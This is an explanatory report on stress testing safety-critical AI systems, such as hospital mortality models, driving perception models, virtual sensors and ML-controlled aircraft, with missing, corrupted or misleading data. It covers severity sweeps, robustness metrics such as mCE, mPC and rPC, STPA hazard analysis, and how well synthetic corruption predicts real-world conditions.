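# Stress testing safety-critical AI with missing, corrupted or misleading data

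## What ordinary performance scores leave out, and how stress tests are chosen

A stress test of an artificial intelligence (AI) system puts the system in conditions harder than normal use to find where and how it fails. Very often, the hard condition is bad data. For example, the tester covers a camera, deletes a laboratory result or feeds in a false position, and records what the system does. Such tests matter most for safety-critical systems, whose errors can kill or injure people or destroy property. These systems include driving software, models that monitor hospital patients, and uncrewed aircraft.

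Developers usually report a system's clean performance, which is its score on complete, undamaged and truthful data. To measure it, they set aside a random part of the data they have collected, train the system on the rest, and count how often it is right on the part they set aside. This score is a fair measure of how the system will do on similar data, but a poor guide for the official who decides on authorisation, the formal permission to use a system, with or without conditions. Someone also has to accept or refuse the residual risk, the risk that remains after testing and fixes, and much of it lies in situations that the set-aside data hardly contain.

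### Hospital models and constructed patients

Intensive-care units can use a model that takes 48 hours of a patient's readings and estimates the patient's risk of dying in hospital. The estimate is a number between 0 and 1, and an estimate above a threshold raises an alert. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) trained such models on public hospital records and then tested them on artificial records of gravely ill patients.

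The study's main dataset, MIMIC-III, holds 21,139 records, of which 13.2% end in death. A model that predicted survival for every patient would be right 86.8% of the time. The 15% of records set aside for ordinary testing contain only about 420 deaths, which have to represent every way an intensive-care patient can get worse.

To go beyond them, the team started from real survivors with healthy vital signs and pushed one or more signs into the critical range, never past the lowest or highest value in the real data. This gave 177,507 test cases. In 126,950 of them several vital signs changed together, in 42,500 two changed, and in 7,075 only one. Another 970 varied the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score of consciousness from 3 to 15 that adds up a patient's eye, speech and movement responses. For the last 12 the team let the model's own errors steer the changes, using gradient ascent:

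x_new = x_old + η · ∇ₓL

Here x is the patient's record, L is the loss (how wrong the model's answer is), and ∇ₓL is the direction of change in the record that increases the loss fastest. The step size η was between 0.001 and 0.2, depending on the vital sign. Repeated steps turn a healthy record into a deteriorating one close to the model's boundary between survival and death.

Every case in the table below called for an alert. Logistic regression is a classical statistical model that adds up weighted summaries of the readings. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network that reads the record hour by hour, and the channel-wise version first processes each vital sign separately.

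| Model | Alerts, one vital sign critical | Alerts, several critical | Alerts, deteriorating patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% | 4 of 12 |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% | 8 of 12 |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% | 4 of 12 |

Overall, the team found that the models missed 66% of the injuries. No model was best on every test. Logistic regression did worst when several vital signs were abnormal and best on the coma scores.

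The 66% does not mean that a hospital using these models would miss two deaths in three. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the cases. The team labelled the other 177,489 using published healthy ranges, counting a patient whose vital signs stayed critical as a death. Some real patients in that state recover, and few may have one vital sign at a critical level for two days while everything else is healthy. Some errors are harder to excuse because the predicted risk moved in the wrong direction. When the team raised six vital signs to critically high values at once, logistic regression gave every resulting patient a lower risk than the healthy patient the team had started from.

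A second task was predicting five-year survival of breast cancer. Accuracy for patients who died is about 90% on the usual test data, but the team's neural network averaged 48.9% on the constructed cases. When the team changed only the size of the tumour, the network raised no alert at any size.

Distance from the training data explains part of the drop. The team measured it with the Wasserstein distance, which for a single vital sign is

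W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

where F(x) and G(x) are the shares of the two datasets with values at or below x. Averaged over all features, the ordinary mortality test set lay 12.4 from the training data, and the cases with several altered vital signs lay 33.4 away. A random split produces a test set that resembles the training set, so it cannot show what happens further out. Pias and colleagues regard the poor results as somewhat expected for that reason, and as unacceptable all the same, because real patients may arrive in these conditions.

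Their attempted fixes, giving more weight to the rarer outcome and generating extra examples of it from the existing ones, had small and uneven effects. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, reacted more strongly than the LSTM but still missed critically slow breathing and critically high temperature. All of these networks are far smaller than current language models, so the figures do not carry over to large systems, although the testing method does.

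### How an average hides a failure

Suppose that a pedestrian detector is right 99.5% of the time in clear air and 60% of the time in fog, and that it meets fog 1% of the time. Its average accuracy is

0.99 × 99.5% + 0.01 × 60% = 98.505% + 0.6% ≈ 99.1%

Fog lowers the detector's average accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points because it is present just 1% of the time the detector is in use. In fog, the detector is wrong 40% of the time, eighty times as often as in clear air, and about 45% of all its errors happen there. If it failed completely in fog, its average accuracy would still be 98.5%.

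In general, if condition i makes up a share pᵢ of use and the system's accuracy there is aᵢ, the average is A = Σ pᵢaᵢ, while the worst case is the smallest aᵢ. A condition with a small pᵢ has little effect on A, however low its aᵢ. The average also changes with the mix of conditions, so the same detector would average 91.6% on a coast with fog 20% of the time. A score therefore applies only to one operating domain, which is the set of conditions, such as weather, place, speed or type of patient, that the makers built the system for and the authorities allow it to work in.

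A random sample may also contain too few rare cases to measure accuracy on them precisely. Among 1,000 random images, about ten will show fog. With ten images, a measured accuracy of 60% has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 15 percentage points, so the tester could hardly tell this detector from one that is right 85% of the time in fog. Collecting 1,000 foggy images would reduce the standard error to about 1.5 points.

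Separate scores for each condition solve the problem for known conditions such as fog, but not for those nobody has thought to list, and learned systems have many of those. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Its reasons include unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input, the opacity of some models and their complex dependence on training data. Developers also change their systems quickly. All this weakens any general conclusion from a particular test. Slides on the guidebook from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, state that evaluators will therefore have to go beyond the test conditions they ran and characterise the system's capabilities, limitations and risks, which will take money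 and time.

Testing a system at selected inputs leaves its behaviour between them unchecked. If a valve works at 20 degrees and at 40, an engineer assumes that it works at 30. This assumption is safe when the output cannot change faster than a known rate L per unit of input, called a Lipschitz bound. If neighbouring test points are a distance d apart, the output at any point between them then differs from the output at the nearer one by at most L × d/2. Learned models seldom have a known L small enough for this limit to be useful.

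One of the hospital networks, the channel-wise LSTM, failed abruptly as a patient's injury worsened. It gave a risk of 0.58 to a patient with full eye and speech scores and a movement score of 3 out of 6. When the movement score was 1, which indicates a worse injury, the risk fell to 0.01. A tester who checked only the milder injury would have missed this failure. Testing a finer grid of values would not solve the problem, because even ten levels for each of the 17 vital signs make 10¹⁷ combinations, without counting how the signs change over 48 hours.

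Smoothness alone would not make such a model safe. A model that returned the same risk for every patient would have L = 0, and Pias and colleagues warn that training for a small L could make medical models even less sensitive to a patient's condition. Testers therefore have to check that the output changes when it should, as well as looking for unwarranted jumps.

An honest evaluation gives both the average result over the expected mix of conditions and the worst results the testers found, with the conditions that produced them. Testers can estimate the average by random sampling, but they are likely to find rare failures only by searching for them deliberately. Even a deliberate search may miss the worst failure.

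### Missing, corrupted and misleading data

The constructed patients were severely ill, but the model received their readings intact. In actual use, readings can be missing, corrupted or misleading. Missing data are inputs that the system expects but does not receive. Corrupted data are accidentally damaged, and may be noisy, blurred, frozen or delayed. Misleading data look sound but are false, by accident or by design.

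| | Driving | Medicine | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The forward radar stops sending | Nobody has entered a blood pressure | A drone loses its data link |
| Corrupted | Rain on the lens blurs the camera image | A loose probe gives a jumpy oxygen reading | Dust degrades an infrared image |
| Misleading by accident | The map shows last year's speed limit | The chart holds another patient's weight | A list of friendly positions is an hour old |
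| Misleading by design | Someone has altered a road sign | A patient invents a history to obtain a drug | An enemy transmits a false satellite-navigation signal |

Testers usually grade corruption by how strong the disturbance is, on a fixed scale such as 1 to 5, and for many sensor faults they can write the disturbance as a formula. Misleading data are hard to grade this way because errors of the same size can have very different effects. For example, one wrong digit in a map may be harmless or fatal, depending on which digit it is.

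Data can also go missing because someone interferes, as when an enemy jams the drone's link. Unlike rain, an opponent can choose to blur an image at the moment when it does most harm. An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen or altered to make the system err, and a good average score over random faults is weak evidence that the system will handle one. Organisations therefore also use red teams, which are people, sometimes aided by software, assigned to make a system fail as a capable opponent would.

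Missing data can easily become misleading data when a system fills in the gaps. Before training their neural networks, Pias and colleagues filled each gap in a patient's record with the most recent reading or, if there was none, a value from the normal range. They also gave the networks a marker showing which values were filled in. Without that marker, a patient whose blood pressure nobody had measured would look exactly like one with normal blood pressure.

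Damaged sensors can be just as misleading. In September 2008, a tyre exploded on a Learjet 60 during takeoff in Columbia, South Carolina, and damaged the landing gear sensors. The aircraft's computer then registered the plane as airborne. When the pilots commanded reverse thrust, it increased forward thrust instead, and the aircraft was destroyed. No AI was involved. John Thomas, an MIT safety engineer who uses the case in teaching, says that many factors contributed, but that the control system worked exactly as its designers had intended. Checking each part against its specification would not have exposed the danger, because the specification did not account for false signals from the landing gear.

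### From a possible loss to a test

A team can't test every condition, so it needs a reason for choosing one over another. The soundest way to choose is to start from a possible accident and work backwards to what could cause it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, does this in four steps. It looks for inadequate control, which can have causes other than a broken part. In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test*, McCafferty and Bumgardner worked through the steps for a remotely piloted model of an Airbus A320 with electric propellers.

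The team first names the losses it wants to prevent. McCafferty and Bumgardner listed injury to people, damage to the aircraft or infrastructure, and loss of the mission or its data. They then identified hazards, which are system states that could lead to a loss, and reworded each as a constraint. For example, the hazard "loss of controlled flight" became the constraint "the aircraft must remain in controlled flight."

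The second step is to draw a control diagram, showing which person or computer gives commands to each part of the system and what feedback comes back. While drawing it, the team found that several of its assumptions about how the aircraft worked were wrong.

In the third step the team takes each command in the diagram and asks when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities:

- the controller does not give a command that the situation requires;
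- it gives a command that it should have withheld;
- it gives the command too early, too late or out of order;
- it stops the command too soon or applies it too long.

McCafferty and Bumgardner derived 73 unsafe commands from an initial 33. One was raising the flaps at low speed, which can cause a loss of control.

In the fourth step, analysts look for reasons why a controller would do such a thing. The decision rule may be faulty, or the controller's picture of the situation, called its process model, may be wrong, for instance because of bad data. In the flaps case, the operator believes the aircraft is flying faster than it is because the display shows a false airspeed or none. Software can also have a wrong process model. General Atomics lost an uncrewed YFQ-42A fighter shortly after takeoff, and a safety review attributed the loss to the autopilot's miscalculation of the aircraft's weight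 and centre of gravity, according to Defence Industry Europe's *General Atomics YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft returns to flight testing*.

Once a team has identified a cause, it can write a test for it. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) gives an example with the X-47B, an uncrewed aircraft for use on carriers. Its landing software has no measurement of the crosswind at the landing site, because the designers considered one redundant. Instead, it estimates the crosswind from the aircraft's sideways slip through the air higher up. If that slip is large, the estimate can mislead the software into aborting the landing, even when there is too little fuel for another attempt. The remote operator could order the aircraft to land anyway, but waits, misled by a landing confirmation that didn't account for crosswind and a ground report that the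 wind is acceptable.

The table carries this example through to a test. Its last two rows are an illustration of how a test team might continue.

| Link in the chain | X-47B example |
|---|---|
| Loss | The aircraft is destroyed |
| Hazard | It is in the air without fuel for another landing attempt |
| Unsafe action | The software aborts a landing when fuel is too low |
| Cause | It infers a strong crosswind at the landing site from slip at altitude |
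| Test condition | Strong wind at altitude, light wind at the site, fuel for one attempt, no crosswind reading |
| Acceptance criterion | No abort in 299 simulated landings |

An acceptance criterion is a limit that the team sets before the test and that the result must meet. The number of runs is 299 because, if the software aborted in 1% or more of such landings, the chance of seeing no abort in 299 independent runs would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. If the simulator is faithful, a result with no aborts would therefore support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 1% in this condition, but not in others. The team could run the same test on the complete system by fault injection, which means deliberately causing a chosen fault in a running system and recording what follows. The results then go into an assurance case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that the system is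 safe enough for a stated use.

Bowers, a flight-test engineer with the US Air Force, and Thomas also applied the method to a real AI-controlled aircraft, the XQ-58A. In July 2023 it became the first drone of the largest US military class to fly under the control of machine-learning agents, which had learned by trial and error in simulation. The aircraft had monitors, components that watch a system while it runs and raise an alarm when inputs or behaviour look wrong. One of them switched the agent off if the aircraft left its speed or altitude limits. The fallback, which is what a system does when it detects that it cannot work normally, was to return control to the remote pilot. According to MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, the engineers had already completed the standard airworthiness and safety assessments when the STPA began.

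The analysts treated the neural network as a black box that could do anything at any time, and asked whether the safeguards around it would cope. They found a gap in the command limiters, which clip each of the agent's commands to a permitted range:

u′ᵢ = min(max(uᵢ, lowᵢ), highᵢ)

The formula handles each command uᵢ separately, so two commands can both lie within their ranges and still be dangerous together. The limiter also does not store earlier commands, so a command that swings back and forth within its range can set off growing oscillations. The team could not easily change the limits at which the monitor switched the agent off, so testing that safeguard would have meant flying the aircraft to its real limits. The remote pilot's display had an "autonomy mode" that did not always mean the agent was flying, which could cause confusion about who was in control. The scripted manoeuvre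 for handing the aircraft back to the pilot also introduced unforeseen risks.

These faults were in the limiters, displays and procedures around the network, so no accuracy score for the agent could have revealed them. An earlier analysis of another neural-network-controlled aircraft, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), drew on the related principle that an automatic recovery must not itself harm the pilot or the aircraft. Crombie (2025) applied the same method beyond vehicles, to a system of two language-processing models that looks for risks common to several space customers, such as shortages of supplies at launch bases.

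STPA's advantage over older methods is less certain than its advocates suggest. In *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), specialists from the US and European aviation regulators, NASA and other bodies used STPA to find flaws in real aircraft systems that professional teams using standard methods had overlooked. The researchers compared the findings with real safety events unknown to either group, which is a strong design. But the overall conclusion rests largely on surveys of participants, about 20 of whom were from the US regulator, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook. The projects were also small, and success depended on having a trained facilitator.

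STPA also takes time. The XQ-58A team held three sessions of four, five and two days, and Bowers and Thomas recommend at least five days for a detailed analysis. They also advise doing it during design, because a team that starts just before the first flight can often only add procedures to a finished aircraft. McCafferty and Bumgardner found it hard to identify specific hardware and software failures with STPA.

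STPA's most important limit is that it is qualitative. It defines a hazard as a state to prevent, whatever its probability. An analyst could use it to discover that a pedestrian detector might fail to command the brakes in fog, and that the team should test for this. The team would still need weather and traffic records to learn that fog makes up 1% of driving, and the test itself to learn that the detector is right 60% of the time in fog.

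## Corrupted sensor data: measuring how performance falls

A pedestrian detector that is right 60% of the time in fog may be nearly perfect in light fog and useless in thick fog. Testers can check this with a severity sweep, in which they corrupt the same test data in several ways, each at several strengths, and score the system on every version. The scores show which faults the system tolerates and how severe the others have to be before it fails.

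### Running a severity sweep

The first step is to choose the faults, ideally from records of how the system's own sensors fail. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) includes ten faults in MuViS-C, its benchmark for virtual sensors. A virtual sensor is a model that estimates something hard to measure, such as a tyre's temperature, from other sensors' readings.

In the table below, xₜ is the correct reading at step t, counting from 0. T is the number of readings the model sees at once, and s is the severity, from 0 to 1. The team first rescaled every sensor's readings to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the constant k = 3 limits a bias, for example, to three standard deviations. The last column is the average error under each fault divided by the error on clean data, across all the team's models and datasets.

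| Fault | Damaged reading | Error relative to clean |
|---|---|---|
| Soft trimming | Beyond ±(1 − s)k, only 40% of the excess remains | 1.07 |
| Hard trimming | Readings beyond ±(1 − s)k stop at that limit | 1.13 |
| Outliers | xₜ plus a random spike of up to ±k, with probability 0.3s | 1.19 |
| Growing scale error | xₜ · (1 + s(k − 1) · t/(T − 1)) | 1.29 |
| Accelerating drift | xₜ + sk · (t/(T − 1))² | 1.45 |
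| Scale error | xₜ · (1 + s(k − 1)) | 1.46 |
| Noise | xₜ + random error with standard deviation sk | 1.55 |
| Steady drift | xₜ + sk · t/(T − 1) | 1.55 |
| Constant bias | xₜ + sk | 1.81 |
| Stuck sensor | sk at every step | 1.92 |

The stuck sensor in the table returns one value throughout. A sensor that freezes partway, at step f, instead repeats its last good reading, x_f, at every later step. With a delay of d steps, the model receives xₜ₋d, a genuine but outdated reading, in place of xₜ. For a car moving at 30 metres per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds means a three-metre error in position. MuViS-C has no delay fault. MultiCorrupt, a driving benchmark that *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) uses, does include timing mismatches between cameras and lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses.

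The second step is to set the severities. Brandt and colleagues used 20, from 0.05 to 1. The same severity can do more harm with one fault than with another. At 0.05, a bias moves the readings by only 0.15 standard deviations, but a stuck sensor already provides no information.

The tester then applies every fault at every severity to held-out data and scores each combination with the same measure used for the clean data. MuViS-C corrupts one sensor at a time, so its six-sensor heart-rate task has 10 × 6 × 20 = 1,200 combinations. Each score is a root-mean-square error, √(mean of (estimate − truth)²), which gives extra weight to large errors.

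When the same scenes are used throughout, any change in the score comes from the damage. But a large corrupted dataset may then contain few independent situations. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) has 600 damaged clips of real driving video, made by applying 12 kinds of damage at five severities to 10 original clips, which are too few to represent the variety of traffic.

Image faults work in the same way. Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, and motion blur averages along one direction. Glare pushes bright areas to the camera's maximum value, which erases the detail in them. Heavy compression discards fine detail and leaves blocky edges. Fog depends on distance, and Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, added it to simulated camera images with a standard optical formula:

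I = J · t + A · (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

J is the pixel's value without fog, A the colour of the fog, d the distance to the object and β the density of the fog. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the strength of its echo is multiplied by e^(−2βd). The densest fog used has a β of 0.06 per metre. In that fog, an object 50 metres away keeps about 5% of its contrast in the camera image, and its lidar echo has 0.25% of its clear-air strength.

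### Summary scores that can disagree

The last step is to reduce the grid to a few numbers. The usual method goes back to ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by applying 15 corruptions at five severities to a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each corruption c, they added up a classifier's error rates E over the severities and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

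CE_c = Σₛ E(s,c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s,c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 results, as a percentage. ResNet-50, a newer network, had an mCE of 76.7, so it made fewer errors than AlexNet on damaged images. But its error rate on clean images was also lower, at 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error first. By that measure, robustness declined slightly from AlexNet to the ResNets.

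Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, dropped the comparison with AlexNet. Their mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the plain average of the scores P over all N_c corruptions and N_s severities, and their relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides it by the clean score:

mPC = (1 / (N_c · N_s)) · Σ_c Σₛ P(c,s)

rPC = mPC / P_clean

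They scored detection accuracy, so higher values were better. Brandt and colleagues replaced P with error and averaged over the sensors as well. In their version, lower values are better, and an rPC of 1 means no decline.

The two measures can favour different models. Suppose that faults raise model A's error from 5 to 12 and model B's from 8 to 12.8. A has the better mPC (12 against 12.8), but B has the better rPC (1.6 against 2.4). If faults are present for a share q of the time, the expected error is 5 + 7q for A and 8 + 4.8q for B. A's is smaller for every q from 0 to 1, so A is the better choice for these faults. B's rPC is lower partly because its error without faults is higher. A's higher rPC is still a useful sign that its advantage shrinks as the data get worse, and that stronger faults than those tested could reverse the order.

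Michaelis and colleagues found this disagreement when they trained a detector on images repainted in the styles of random paintings, to make it rely less on texture. On one dataset, its rPC improved from 50.2% to 65.6%, but its mPC fell from 18.2 to 14.1 because it became much worse on clean images. Training on both original and repainted images gave the best mPC, 20.4, with an rPC of 58.9%.

Both measures also give every combination equal weight, although mild faults may be far more common than severe ones. An average over severities can hide a sudden failure. In *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a driving model's planned path was off by an average of 0.39 metres in normal light, 0.39 in slight darkness, 0.40 in moderate darkness and 0.91 in deep darkness. Its collision rate stayed at 0.14% until the last level, where it rose to 0.46%. The average error over the three dark levels is 0.57 metres, which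 is not close to the error at any of them.

Brandt and colleagues added a third measure, the baseline crossing severity, to catch such failures. It is the lowest severity at which any fault on any sensor makes the model no better than always guessing the average of the training data.

### Results for virtual sensors

MuViS-C has nine datasets. Two are for estimating air pollution in Beijing, and three are for estimating the sideways speed of racing cars. The other four are for estimating heart rate from wristband sensors, a battery's charge, a tyre's temperature and a chemical concentration in a simulated plant.

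Brandt and colleagues tested four kinds of neural network and two models made of many small decision trees, XGBoost and CatBoost. They also trained one of the networks, a transformer called TST, in three ways meant to make it robust. In adversarial training, they added to the training data small disturbances chosen to increase the network's error. In sensor dropout, they blanked out random sensors. In repair pretraining, the network first learned to reconstruct damaged readings.

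In the table, the overall clean error and mPC are relative to the best model on each dataset, so a model that was best on every dataset would score 1. The heart-rate errors are in beats per minute.

| Model | Clean error, overall | mPC, overall | rPC, overall | Heart rate: clean error | Heart rate: mPC | Heart rate: rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1.45 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 9.51 | 12.38 | 1.30 |
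| CatBoost | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.39 | 9.02 | 11.46 | 1.27 |
| ModernTCN | 1.03 | 1.40 | 2.11 | 2.41 | 5.27 | 2.19 |
| PatchTSMixer | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 9.32 | 10.25 | 1.10 |
| xLSTM-Mixer | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.53 | 7.37 | 9.65 | 1.31 |
| TST | 1.33 | 1.48 | 1.72 | 6.89 | 12.52 | 1.82 |
| TST, adversarial training | 1.76 | 1.43 | 1.25 | 13.07 | 15.36 | 1.18 |
| TST, sensor dropout | 1.69 | 1.62 | 1.48 | 12.05 | 15.33 | 1.27 |
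| TST, repair pretraining | 1.60 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 15.47 | 23.53 | 1.52 |

On heart rate, faults raised the error of the ordinary TST by 82% and that of the adversarially trained TST by only 18%. But the adversarially trained network's error on clean data, 13.07, was higher than the ordinary network's average error on damaged data, 12.52. A buyer who looked only at rPC would choose the network that was less accurate on both clean and damaged data. For tyre temperature, however, adversarial training reduced the clean error from 3.79 to 3.46 and the mPC from 8.17 to 4.57.

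ModernTCN was the most accurate model on clean data, but its accuracy fell the most under faults. On heart rate, its lead was large enough that it remained the most accurate under faults. On tyre temperature, its error rose from 2.36 to 11.39, the worst result of any model. A developer who tested it only on heart rate would have missed this. The two tree models held up well on most tasks without special training.

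Every model did no better than guessing the average for at least one combination of dataset, sensor and fault. For heart rate, guessing the average gives an error of about 22.8 beats per minute, and TST with repair pretraining had a larger error than that on average over all the faults. The tasks differed greatly in difficulty. On the chemical plant task, six of the nine models stayed within 1% of their error on clean data on average, whereas on the battery task every model's error at least doubled.

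These results assume that nobody notices the fault. When the team instead assumed that a monitor had identified the bad sensor and replaced its readings with their usual average, the error of the network trained with sensor dropout was only 3.4% higher than on clean data.

The benchmark damages only one sensor at a time, although heat or water can affect several together. The team trained each model only once per dataset, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. They did not test whether the rankings would change with a limit other than three standard deviations.

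### Cameras and lidar in driving

Driving models also score well on clean data and decline unevenly when the data is corrupted. In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared models that use camera images to plan a car's path for the next four seconds. They tested the models on 12,146 recorded scenes and gave each plan a score from 0 to 100 for safety, progress and comfort. They then blurred the images, halved their brightness, added motion blur and noise, and compressed them heavily.

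| Model | Clean score | Average over five corruptions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveBase+ | 91.27 | 90.78 | 0.49 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 90.91 | 89.93 | 0.98 |
| Qwen-Drive | 90.50 | 88.62 | 1.88 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.35 | 88.49 | 1.86 |
| AutoVLA | 89.48 | 83.92 | 5.56 |
| NoRD, imitation training only | 76.57 | 75.88 | 0.69 |

DriveBase+, the team's own model, had the best score on clean images and under each of the five corruptions. AutoVLA was 1.4 points behind ReCogDrive-8B on clean images but 10 points behind at half brightness. NoRD had the second-smallest drop in the table but by far the lowest scores, which again shows that a small drop doesn't mean a model is good.

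Simulated snow considerably changed the ranking of the 11 models. In 17 of the 55 possible pairs, the model with the better score on clean data did worse in snow. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, is therefore (38 − 17)/55 = 0.38, where 1 would mean the same order. The scores come from recorded scenes in which other road users do not react to the car, so they are not crash rates.

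Fog can have a much larger effect on a detector that was not trained on foggy images. Panwar and colleagues trained a vehicle detector on clear simulated images, where its average precision was 0.692 out of 1. This fell to 0.561 with 165 metres of visibility, 0.459 with 100 metres and 0.272 with 50 metres. Separate detectors trained on each fog density scored 0.693, 0.716 and 0.647.

Cleaning up the foggy images before detection recovered at most about half of the loss. The cleaning method whose output looked most like the clear originals was not the best for detection. A method from 2009 matched or beat it in every fog, even though by one standard measure its images were less like the originals than the untreated foggy ones. Testers should therefore measure detection directly, since image quality can be a poor guide to it.

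Training cannot prevent some losses in performance. In the densest fog, the simulated lidar received almost nothing from beyond 36 metres. Adding radar, which fog hardly affects, to a camera and lidar system raised its average precision in that fog only from 0.655 to 0.663, but the simulated radar faced forward and covered fewer than half of the vehicles in range. If the sensors cannot detect objects far enough ahead for a given speed, the makers have to lower the speed or exclude dense fog from the operating domain.

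Systems that combine cameras and lidar can often compensate when only one sensor is damaged. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports a system that kept at least 99.2% of its accuracy when lidar data were sparse, partly missing or disturbed by interference. In snow, which degrades both sensors, it did worse than an earlier system, RoboFusion. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) points out that existing methods simulate damage to the camera or the lidar alone, although severe weather may affect both at once. Single-sensor tests can therefore make a combined system look safer in bad weather than it is.

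*Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) tested lidar-only models that label each point of a scan, and they had particular trouble with sensor-level problems, namely interference between lidars, incomplete echoes and a change of sensor. Training for robustness brings moderate gains. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested detectors on a mixture of six corruptions at severity 4 of 5. Robustness training raised the precision of two car detectors from 61.0 to 64.4 and from 62.2 to 67.1, but one pedestrian detector's precision, already very low, fell from 4.2 to 3.9.

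Such figures are hard to compare between papers. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026), for example, gives new results for severity 2 only, beside published results averaged over five severities. The paper warns against reading the two sets together as a ranking.

### Whether synthetic damage predicts real damage

Nearly all of these results come from good data that software corrupted. The main objection is that real fog, dirt and glare may affect a model differently. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using models that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared each model's accuracy on synthetic corruptions of medium severity with its accuracy on real photographs taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night.

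| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable stand-in for comparing models overall, though not for every condition. Even the overall correlation leaves about 42% of the variation between models unexplained (1 − 0.759²). The weak result for night is unsurprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter. The result for fog is plausibly weak because the standard fog corruption lays a random cloud pattern over the image and ignores distance, whereas real fog hides far objects first. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes such overlays, which are meant to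 stress a model, from physical simulations, in which severity corresponds to something measurable such as visibility.

A high correlation also gives little information about the size of the loss. If real snow reduced every model's accuracy by exactly twice as much as synthetic snow did, the correlation between the two losses would still be 1. Synthetic tests can therefore help a developer choose between models, but they are weak evidence that a model meets an acceptance criterion in real weather.

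An earlier comparison suggests that improvements on synthetic corruptions can be smaller on real photographs. Training on original and repainted images raised the score of Michaelis and colleagues' detector from 12.2 to 17.2 on synthetic corruptions of street scenes, a gain of 41%. On real photographs from another driving dataset, the same approach raised the score from 23.6 to 24.2 in snow and from 21.5 to 22.5 at night, gains of 3% and 5%. Part of the difference may be that the real conditions were milder. The team found that many images labelled "rainy" showed only wet roads.

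The photographs Agnihotri and colleagues used have no separate categories for dirt or glare, so their correlations do not settle the question for either. For *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected some of the missing data by driving about 700 kilometres around Beijing in winter with a camera, a lidar and two radars. Their recordings include about 600 frames in strong light, as well as images blurred by mist or dust. They paired the real recordings with simulated versions of the same conditions and found noticeable visual differences. They also note that existing simulations omit effects such as ice on the sensor and snow-covered cars.

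Developers can make synthetic damage more realistic by adjusting it to match real measurements. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, uses a level of synthetic rain or snow only if certain image statistics fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of those in real bad-weather photographs. The paper acknowledges that this checks how the images look and does not show that models would rank the same way in real weather. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) found that training a lidar detector on simulated snow helped most when combined with real snow data.

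Checks against real conditions remain uncommon in the related field of choosing test inputs for neural networks. Of the 26 papers surveyed in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), eight used corrupted data and only two used naturally occurring changes.

### Training on the test corruptions

A model can also do well on a corruption test because it was trained on the same corruptions. Training a network on noisy images teaches it to ignore that kind of noise, but not necessarily to handle fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discouraged training on the ImageNet-C corruptions and asked researchers who did so to state it clearly. Michaelis and colleagues likewise reserved their 15 corruptions for the final test and supplied four others for development.

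Fu and colleagues tested whether training on some kinds of corruption helps a driving model handle others. They trained the model on equal parts clean, blurred and darkened images. Its average performance drop on blurred and darkened test images shrank from 2.20 points to 0.38, and its performance on clean images did not fall. On three corruptions it had not seen, the average drop shrank by 0.61 points in the run they examined. Almost all of that improvement came from motion blur, which is similar to the blur used in training. Performance on compressed and noisy images hardly improved.

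The virtual-sensor results follow a similar pattern. During repair pretraining, TST was trained on blanked-out, biased and noisy readings. It had the lowest rPC of all the models on biases, stuck sensors and both kinds of drift, which resemble the blanked-out and biased readings. However, XGBoost did better on noise, even though it had no such pretraining.

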